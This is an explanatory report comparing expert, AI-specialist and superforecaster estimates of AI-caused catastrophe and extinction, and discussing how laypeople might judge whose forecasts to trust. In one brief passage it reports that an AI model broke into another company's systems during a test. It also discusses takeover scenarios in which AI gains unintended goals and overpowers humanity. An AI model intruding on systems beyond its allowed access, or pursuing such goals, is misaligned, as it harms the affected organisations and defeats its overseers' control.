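Two surveys of the same small field, conducted only months apart, produced medians of 10% and 30%. Readers can learn very little from a difference of that size between two groups of specialists unless the samples and the wording match.

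Bensinger had also predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a risk much like the one in his question about safety research. Only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) did, and he published his incorrect prediction with the results.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most surveys collect people's first answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and how to improve it, tried to get better answers by having people argue with each other for months. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two kinds of participant, superforecasters and experts in fields that bear on humanity's survival. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains the hope that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce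 good estimates that both groups could accept.

The tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters. The others were specialists in AI (about 30 people), nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Among the specialists, 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament's specialists therefore came partly from the same community as the Summit's guests.

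Participants worked through 59 questions in four stages, from June to the end of October. They made their first forecasts alone. Then the organisers put them in teams, where they debated, revised their forecasts and wrote up the main arguments on each side. Later, teams also exchanged arguments with each other, and participants could revise again.

The organisers offered money for accuracy and for persuasive written reasons. Accuracy is easy to reward when a question resolves within a few years, but not when it resolves in 2100. For questions about the years after 2030, participants therefore gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other specialists and superforecasters would say, scoring higher the closer those predictions came. This method, called *reciprocal scoring*, rewards people for knowing what others believe, in the hope that people who are good at this also forecast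 events well.

The people with the best reciprocal scores gave lower risks. The top fifth of AI specialists gave a median 3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI specialists. This is weak evidence that better forecasters are less worried. That top fifth is only a handful of people, and the superforecasters scored higher than the specialists only because they were better at predicting each other. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the specialists. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who often discuss forecasts together, so they may already know each other's opinions. Nobody has yet shown that people with better reciprocal scores make more accurate forecasts over many decades.

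The tournament asked about two outcomes. In an AI catastrophe, AI causes more than 10% of all humans to die within five years. In an AI extinction, it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. These were the medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
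| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The definition of extinction is strict. If AI killed 99.99% of humanity, about 800,000 people would survive, and this would not count as extinction. One team noted that about ten thousand people are thought to live in groups with no contact with the rest of the world, and an AI might have no reason to hunt them down. The tournament also had no question about disempowerment. A specialist who expects AI to take control permanently but leave most people alive could therefore have given 3% in the tournament and 25% at the Summit without contradiction.

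The specialists' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030, their median is 200 times as high, although both figures are tiny.

Part of the gap by 2100 comes from the superforecasters' doubts that very powerful AI will arrive. In a questionnaire after the tournament, participants gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 if, by 2070, AI could cheaply replace human labour or had changed the world about as much. On that assumption, the median among superforecasters who responded rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' median rose from 2% to 6%. Even when both groups assumed powerful AI, the specialists' median was six times as high. The question didn't specify AI as the cause, so some of the rise may reflect other dangers.

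The tournament's figures for extinction from any cause are 6% for specialists and 1% for superforecasters. They are easy to mistake for figures about AI. Ezra Karger, who led the project, gives them correctly in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *#200* (2024), but later recalls them as the figures for AI.

### Disagreement within the groups

The disagreement within each group is far larger than the gap between their medians. Among superforecasters' nonzero estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, the highest was 100 billion times the lowest. The AI specialists' estimates were spread fairly evenly from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, apart from two that were far lower.

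Across both groups, again without the zeros, the middle 90% of answers ran from about 1 in a million to 37%, a gap of about 13 in log odds. The gap between the two groups' medians, 0.38% and 3%, is about 2. A reader who knows only whether someone is a superforecaster or an AI specialist can therefore infer rather little about that person's estimate.

The answers were not fully independent either. The reading material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates: four of 5%, one of 1 in 10, one of "0 to 10%" and one of 0.05%. A participant who gave 22% suspected that many people saw 10% as the highest reasonable estimate and didn't want to go above it. The list might have pulled very worried people down and unworried people up, but it can't explain the gap between the groups, because the superforecasters had the same list and still ended up far lower.

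### Why the two sides did not converge

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much. They say this would be puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially on questions that won't be settled soon enough for a wrong answer to embarrass them. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were about AI in the long run, the same mistake Bensinger had made about his own colleagues.

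This explanation is plausible, but it applies to both sides. The unworried participants had just as little reason to fear that events would soon prove them wrong about 2100, and they did not change their estimates much either.

The debate may also have been too limited to change many minds. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months but produced little after the first couple of weeks, because participants spread their attention over too many questions. He said many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was the same hype that had disappointed before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Another participant reported that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. Better conditions might not have helped much. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results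 from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a smaller follow-up with 22 people still left the concerned participants with an estimate of 20% and the sceptics with 0.12%.

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of the shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on them overall.

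### Newer forecasts of an AI catastrophe

The same organisation now runs a panel to repeat such questions as AI changes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of leading AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel gave forecasts for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the same threshold as in the 2022 tournament.

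The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates under two assumptions about AI progress by 2030. If progress is slow, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The medians without either assumption come from Insider.gr, a Greek news site relaying a Bloomberg article.

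| Group and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

Assuming rapid progress, the experts' estimate for 2100 is twice the one they give without assuming any pace of progress, and five times the one they give for slow progress. One can therefore truthfully report either multiple as the effect of rapid progress.

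A reader can use the table to see what their own view of AI progress would imply. Someone who accepts the experts' estimates of 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, and thinks rapid progress is 80% likely and slow progress 20% likely, should put the risk by 2100 at 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%. Reversing the two likelihoods gives 3.6%. This calculation ignores rates of progress between slow and rapid, but it shows that a person can disagree with the panel's 5% without disagreeing about how dangerous powerful AI would be.

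The superforecasters' median for 2100 barely differs from the 2022 median of 2.13%. The panel's experts gave a median of 5%, while the tournament's AI specialists gave 12%. So the gap between experts and superforecasters depends a lot on which experts one asks. The lower expert figure doesn't mean that experts have become less worried, because the panel's experts are a different group.

The superforecasters gave lower figures even though they thought AI would probably do serious harm. Their median probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts. The two groups differ on whether harm could reach hundreds of millions of deaths. In their written reasons, some panel members expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before harm reached that scale.

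Everyone on the panel answered before late July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The next round that includes this question may show whether the news changed anyone's mind.

### A catastrophe that isn't extinction

The highest recent figures for a near-term AI "catastrophe" are about much smaller harms than the extremely bad outcomes this report considers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which researchers at MIT and elsewhere asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The study used three rounds of the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

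The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons. The estimates for all 24 risks stayed above 5% even if people took practical steps to reduce the danger.

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in ten years is for the death of every human. The Delphi study's 21.5% in five years also covers much smaller catastrophes, so it is easy to misread as far more alarming. The study counts more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. One million deaths would be about one in 8,000 people, while the forecasting panel's catastrophe would kill roughly 800 million, or one in ten.

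Harm can meet the Delphi study's financial threshold for a catastrophe without anyone dying. In 2025 the FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime. If AI progress is rapid, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts see a one-in-four chance that this figure reaches at least $93 billion by 2031. Cybercrime in one country could therefore come close to that threshold.

It would also be a mistake to combine the risks, because the 18 dangers are far from independent. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the dangers were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

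Saeri and colleagues note that their percentages summarise expert beliefs, not measured frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could push some risks above or below 10%. Their figures are also means, while most other figures from specialists and forecasters are medians.

Even careful researchers can blur the distinction between AI specialists and forecasters. In their introduction, Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That was the AI specialists' median, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

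In the table below, rows with the same letter are for the same question, so comparing them can show how groups differ. A gap between rows with different letters may come entirely from the wording of the questions. All figures are medians except the last.

| Question | Group and year of answers | Outcome | Cause | By | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tournament's AI specialists, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | AI | 2100 | 3% |
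| A | Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| B | Tournament's AI specialists, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | AI | 2100 | 12% |
| B | Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | AI | 2100 | 2.13% |
| B | Panel's AI experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | AI | 2100 | 5% |
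| B | Panel's superforecasters, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | AI | 2100 | 2.4% |
| C | Panel's AI experts, 2026 | As in B, if AI progress is rapid by 2030 | AI | 2100 | 10% |
| D | Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any | 2100 | 25% |
| E | AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | AI | No date | 10% |
| F | Bensinger's respondents, 2021 | Future drastically less valuable than it could have been | AI not doing what its deployers intended | No date | 30% |
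| G | The other survey of specialists, 2021 | Existential catastrophe | AI, including misuse | No date | 10% |
| H | Delphi study's experts, 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | AI with dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

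## Judging who is an expert on this question

The tournament's AI specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and its superforecasters put it at 0.38%. A reader who can't check either figure might try to work out which group knows more. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes the general problem. A layperson hears two supposed experts contradict each other and doesn't know enough about the subject to judge their claims directly. Jurors are in this position when the expert witnesses for the two sides disagree. Some philosophers had argued that a layperson can only trust an expert blindly. Goldman thought people could often do better, and suggested five kinds of evidence to look for:

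- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what third parties think of their competence, including formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman also distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert holds a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions correctly. In the weaker sense, an expert only has to know the evidence, the arguments and who holds which opinion. Many AI risk specialists are clearly experts on AI catastrophe in the weaker sense, but nobody can yet show that they, or anyone else, are experts in the strong sense, because nobody knows which beliefs about the outcome are true.

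### Building AI and foreseeing its effects

Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines* (2021), argued against relying on AI researchers alone for forecasts about AI. He compared it to relying on solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. Such companies have some relevant knowledge, but forecasting is a different activity from building things. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* similarly argues that a specialist in one type of algorithm can publish AI papers without being good at thinking about trends across the whole field.

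Cars are a useful comparison. An engineer in 1900 could have explained better than anyone how an engine worked and how much faster it might soon run. That knowledge would have helped only a little in forecasting the number of road deaths by 2000, which also depended on speed limits, drink-driving laws, seat belts and where people chose to live.

Karnofsky's larger claim was that no established field studies when AI will become powerful enough to transform the world. Comparing AI systems with brains requires neuroscience, judging whether AI could make the economy grow explosively requires economics and economic history, and judging whether today's excitement resembles past hype requires history. No job or credential covers all of these. He also doubted that an academic field would naturally grow up around such forecasts. Political scientists, for example, study how governments and voters affect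 each other, but predicting who will win the next election is a separate craft.

His argument applies even more strongly to extinction, which depends on when powerful AI arrives and on many other things. It also remains fairly convincing. The Forecasting Research Institute now asks a standing panel about AI every month, but regular forecasts don't amount to a mature field whose members test and correct each other's theories.

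Karnofsky had some sympathy with people who would ignore everybody until such a field exists, and he agreed that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. But he thought powerful AI might arrive before any consensus did. He also couldn't see how a true idea would ever win acceptance if people ignored every idea that lacked a consensus. That is a good reason to examine the case for AI risk now, but not to believe it, since false ideas also start out without a consensus.

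Technical knowledge still matters for parts of the question. A typical argument that AI will end in catastrophe depends on several claims, and different people know about each.

| Claim | Knowledge that bears on it |
|---|---|
| AI will come to outperform people at nearly everything | AI research, computing costs, economics |
| Training can give an AI system goals its makers didn't intend | AI research |
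| Developers would fail to notice or correct this in time | AI research, safety testing, how companies behave under pressure |
| Such a system could kill or permanently overpower humanity | Microbiology, computer security, military affairs |
| Governments would not prevent it | Politics, law, history |

AI researchers deserve the most attention on how training shapes an AI system's goals and whether developers could detect a bad goal, but they have no special authority on whether an AI could kill everyone. Eric Xing, for example, has commented on how hard it is to make a virus. His remarks deserve attention mainly because he trained in biology, and they would deserve almost as much if he had never worked on AI.

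### Arguments, numbers and credentials

Laypeople can't check most of the technical claims in an expert's argument, but they can watch how experts respond to each other. If one expert has an answer to every objection and the other never does, Goldman takes that as some sign that the first knows more. He warns against giving much weight to how quick and fluent the answers are, because trained debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are.

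The exchange between Xing and Nate Soares shows how hard this is to apply. Xing listed obstacles to making a plague. Soares's appeal to methods no human has imagined doesn't remove any of them, but the list doesn't rule out such methods either. Anyone judging the debate would have to decide which of them has the burden of proof, and that is a large part of their disagreement.

An argument that nobody has rebutted may be strong, or its best critics may not have bothered with it. Karnofsky tried to find out which was true of his. Open Philanthropy, the organisation he then helped to lead, turned its arguments about the timing of powerful AI into technical reports and asked machine learning researchers, neuroscientists and economists to review them. Some reviewers disagreed on significant points, but he found no report that contradicted a clear consensus. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*,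 an outside check of his post, judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports. Karnofsky accepted that people with devastating objections might still find the idea too silly to engage with. Reviewing a report on when powerful AI will arrive also doesn't necessarily test the claim that it will kill people.

Surveys have reached far more AI researchers than AI risk specialists, but a larger group deserves more weight only if its members are reasonably reliable and didn't simply copy their opinions from one another. Goldman says he wouldn't advise a layperson to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

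The best argument for treating AI researchers as experts on this question is that they understand AI systems, and that universities and journals have checked their competence. Most of them also don't depend on work on AI risk for their income. But their credentials certify that they can make AI work, and many have barely thought about its long-run effects. Their answers to closely related survey questions also conflict.

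AI risk specialists have studied this question directly, often for years, and are the most likely to know the standard objections and replies. But hardly anyone can certify their expertise except other specialists. A professor of medicine can vouch for a young doctor because the professor's own patients have visibly recovered. A senior AI risk specialist can vouch that a younger one reasons well, but has no similar results to show that their own judgement is sound. People who were already worried about AI are also more likely to enter the field.

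Superforecasters are the only candidates whose credential is a track record, but they earned it on questions that resolve quickly, usually about kinds of events that have happened many times before. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Tetlock's research made superforecasters famous, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the method's limits.

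### The track records

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of expertise a layperson can get. In 2000, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check by looking up. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can conclude that the astronomer knows something they don't.

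In an early attempt to test expertise on AI, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared old predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They reported in 2012 that the experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. AI Impacts later reported an error in that comparison, so the result shouldn't count against AI researchers.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a better test, because specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions in the same months of 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of these questions had known answers, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI. The first three rows of the table cover language models' scores on standard tests, and the last covers AI systems reaching gold-medal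 level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which they did in July 2025.

| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. For each of the four results, the specialists gave what happened 2.2 to 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. A typical result, taken alone, therefore multiplies the odds that the specialists understood AI progress better by about 3. Four independent results would multiply them by about 65, but these four came largely from the same rapid improvement in language models, so the right number is between 3 and 65, and probably nearer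 to 3.

On climate technology, the superforecasters did better than the specialists. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. In these examples, the superforecasters expected less change than the specialists did, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

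Across all the resolved questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the typical specialist or superforecaster failed to beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and such rules predict these well.

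In a newer example, the same organisation asked its current expert panel in November and December 2025 how well the best AI model would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

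A commenter on that post replied that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. The best four models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, so by that count GPT-5.2 added two. This makes the jump look smaller, but the experts had still expected that score to take five years.

Much the same happened in spring 2026 with a measure from METR, which tests how long a software task AI can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. The panel forecast the longest task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes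 for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### From benchmarks to extinction

These misses were all underestimates of AI progress, but they don't show that the people who made them also underestimated the danger. If worried people had understood AI better, tournament participants with more accurate short-run forecasts should have tended to give higher risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found no such pattern. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

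A better test might still give a different result. The accuracy scores covered 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, and the groups hardly differed in accuracy, so there was little difference in skill to correlate with anything else. A score based only on AI questions might change the result, though it would depend heavily on the one large surprise about language models.

Progress on benchmarks is also evidence mainly about whether very powerful AI will arrive, and much less about what it would do afterwards. Suppose the benchmark results convinced a superforecaster that powerful AI was certain by 2070. Judging by the questionnaire that followed the tournament, their estimate of the chance of extinction should rise about fourfold, to 1%. That would still be a sixth of the specialists' estimate, and mathematics tests provide little evidence about the remaining gap.

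Something like this may be happening already. The panel estimates AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale that ranks credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, its superforecasters raised their estimate about twice as much as the experts did. In spring 2026 they also expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years before the experts' median date. Yet their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was almost the same as what superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament. The two groups of superforecasters may not be the same people, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that someone can come to expect much faster AI progress without becoming much more afraid of it.

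Forecasters can't build up a track record on extinction itself either. Suppose Clara gives a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years and David gives 0.1%. If humanity survives, Clara will have given that outcome 90% and David 99.9%, so the odds that David is the better forecaster should grow by a factor of only 0.999 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to compare their forecasts.

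### Who gains from which answer

People deserve less trust when they give the answer that benefits them. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This difference could have arisen without anyone lying. The companies may have funded studies mainly of their most promising drugs, and researchers can sincerely come to believe what their sponsors want to hear.

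AI company staff often hold shares in their employer that could lose much of their value if governments restricted the technology, which gives them a reason to play down the risk. But they also have reasons to play it up, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful, which can attract investors, and because strict rules may burden small competitors more than large companies. Academics without shares still have grants and careers that depend on AI's promise, and few people like to think that their life's work is dangerous.

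AI risk specialists have the opposite incentive. Many depend on donors who believe the threat is serious. A specialist who concluded that the risk was negligible might have to find another job and could lose friends. Goldman notes that a whole research community competing for money can get into the habit of overstating its evidence to outsiders, who find this kind of bias especially hard to detect. It could equally affect AI risk specialists and researchers on AI's present harms, who compete with each other for attention.

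Superforecasters probably have the least money at stake, but protecting their reputations gives them a reason to keep their estimates of extinction risk low. A high estimate could embarrass them for decades, while nobody would be left to blame them if a low one proved wrong.

Statements that go against a person's interests are more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of company researchers would publicly warn of extinction if the danger were high, and 2% would if it were low. If a researcher picked at random has given the warning, a reader should multiply the odds that the danger is high by 10. If the researcher hasn't, the reader should multiply the odds by 80/98, or about 0.8, which barely changes them. The same reasoning applies in the opposite direction when an AI risk specialist says publicly that the risk is small.

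However, the reader has to pick the researcher before knowing the researcher's view. Among 1,000 company researchers, about 20 would give the warning even if the danger were low, and journalists would quote those 20. The relevant evidence is the share of researchers who speak out, which news reports rarely give. Some researchers also have reasons to lean either way. Evan Hubinger's employer sells AI, but his speciality is preventing AI from going wrong. Jacob Coxon gave up his job when he made his accusations, which is good evidence that he believes them but much weaker evidence that he is right.

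### Checking one person's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else, and he did more than almost anyone to develop the arguments for it. In 2022 he wrote as if AI were virtually certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk a great deal. Garfinkel was also worried about AI, but he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

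His two clearest examples are old. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) to arrive by 2010 and to destroy humanity by default. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010.

Other examples are matters of judgement. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team with modest computers using a few deep insights to build an AI that could rewrite itself, and whose abilities would then grow explosively. AI has since advanced with the help of enormous computing power and data, as Hanson's side of the debate would suggest. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel also argues that Yudkowsky's 50% estimate of doom in the early 2010s rested on arguments with important gaps.

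Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked these examples. He later explained that he had read a lot of old material, formed the impression that Yudkowsky kept making dramatic and overconfident predictions, and used the examples that came to mind first. He admitted that he had not done enough to defend his claim about how much weight Yudkowsky should get. Because a list of failures leaves out the successes, it can't show how often a person fails. Still, the 1999 prediction shows that Yudkowsky is capable of being very confident and very wrong about the end of the world, even allowing for his age at the time.

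The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected strongly in the replies. He thought Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, but that people who break new ground end up with mixed records, and that those with cleaner records have mostly avoided making big claims. He also said the effective altruism community had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's views over ten years, which he found more compelling than any evidence in Garfinkel's post. But Yudkowsky's writing helped persuade that community, so its agreement with him is not independent confirmation. Garfinkel replied that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers can become attached to their theories, and some people are early only because they are too quick to be confident.

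Ngo's better objection is that such a check doesn't separate people's own judgment from what they borrow from others. Some people publish their independent impressions, while others publish all-things-considered views, which also draw on other people's opinions. Borrowing those opinions makes a record look better even if the person has contributed nothing of their own, so readers who defer only to people with good records may be deferring to people who were themselves deferring. Before marking Yudkowsky down against a more cautious researcher, a reader should ask whether that researcher would have done any better without relying on other people's opinions.

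Ngo and another AI safety researcher, Rohin Shah, also disagreed about whether the exact number matters. Ngo thinks deferring to experts is mainly useful for finding out which ideas deserve attention, and that a reader can correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still learn a lot from him. Shah replied that people who have to spend money need the number as well. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing extinction from a pandemic matters in only 1 future in 10,000, but if the figure is below 50%, it matters in more than half. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky's estimate was 99.99%, and accepted that this might be wrong.

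Someone who wants a probability should side with Shah on this, but can still take Ngo's advice to study Yudkowsky's arguments. Garfinkel's findings are a reason to move Yudkowsky's near-certainty towards the middle, but they aren't evidence that the risk is close to zero. Similarly, the 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave to the Olympiad gold medal is a reason to distrust their very low figures about AI, but it isn't evidence that AI will kill everyone.

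## Finding what the disagreement is about

A reader who can't tell which expert to trust can still find out where two experts disagree. The reader can split the claim that AI will end in catastrophe into the steps it depends on, then ask each expert how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying an expert's answers gives that expert's probability for this route to catastrophe.

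In an invented example, Erin and Frank do this for the years up to 2100.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Erin | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| AI comes to outperform people at nearly everything | 90% | 90% |
| Some of these systems have harmful goals their makers didn't intend | 60% | 20% |
| Developers fail to notice or correct this in time | 60% | 20% |
| Such a system could kill or permanently overpower humanity | 75% | 20% |
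| Governments don't prevent it | 60% | 20% |
| **All five** | **15%** | **0.14%** |

Neither Erin nor Frank gives an extreme answer on any line. Erin's answers are three or four times as high as Frank's on four lines, and multiplied together, those differences make her total a hundred times his.

Erin and Frank already agree that AI will outperform people, so they have more to gain from discussing the other four steps. But no single discussion will settle much of their disagreement. If Frank accepted Erin's 60% for unintended goals, his total would rise only from 0.14% to 0.43%. If he also accepted her figure for developers, it would reach 1.3%.

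### The trouble with multiplying

Splitting an argument for catastrophe into more steps can lower the total probability without any new evidence, because people who are unsure tend to give each step a middling probability. Someone who gives 70% to each of four steps gets a total of 24%. If they split the same argument into ten steps and still give 70% to each, they get 3%. A single list also covers only one route to catastrophe, and there might be others, such as a terrorist deliberately using AI to cause one.

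The same habit can push up the estimated chance of catastrophe. If someone lists four things that must go right for humanity to survive and gives each a 70% chance, multiplying those chances gives a 24% chance of survival and a 76% chance of catastrophe.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes debates among forecasters who reasoned in both ways. One participant, under the alias Teshi, noticed that unworried forecasters tended to multiply the probabilities of the steps to extinction, while worried forecasters tended to multiply the probabilities of the steps to survival. Teshi called these styles "default-success" and "default-failure".

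Multiplying is still sound if people estimate each probability assuming that the earlier lines on the list are true. For the last line of his list, Frank has to imagine a world in which developers have already failed to notice a dangerous AI. Governments may well be struggling in such a world, so his 20% should probably be higher than if he considered governments on their own. He should then add the probability of any other routes to disaster. As a check, he can list what survival requires. If the probabilities from the two lists don't add up to 100%, at least one list contains a mistake.

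### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know why the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had changed so few minds. In April and May 2023 they ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their views. They chose 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Most were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, or by other people in effective altruism.

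The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* series and other material on AI risk, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Everyone argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, during which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

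All of them estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

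In log odds, the gap between the medians shrank from 5.8 to 5.3. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously, which happened after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Only one gave a reason that sounds like an argument from the other side, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

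The two groups seem to have understood each other fairly well. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and opponents of each view listed much the same arguments for it as its supporters did. For example, both groups reported that sceptics think killing everyone is hard, and that concerned people think nobody knows how to align a powerful AI. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding in one place and strong evidence in another. "Moderate" seems right, because it is easier to summarise an argument than to see why someone finds it convincing.

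### The same people on other outcomes

The gap depended heavily on which outcome the participants were estimating.

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 5.3 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 3.8 |
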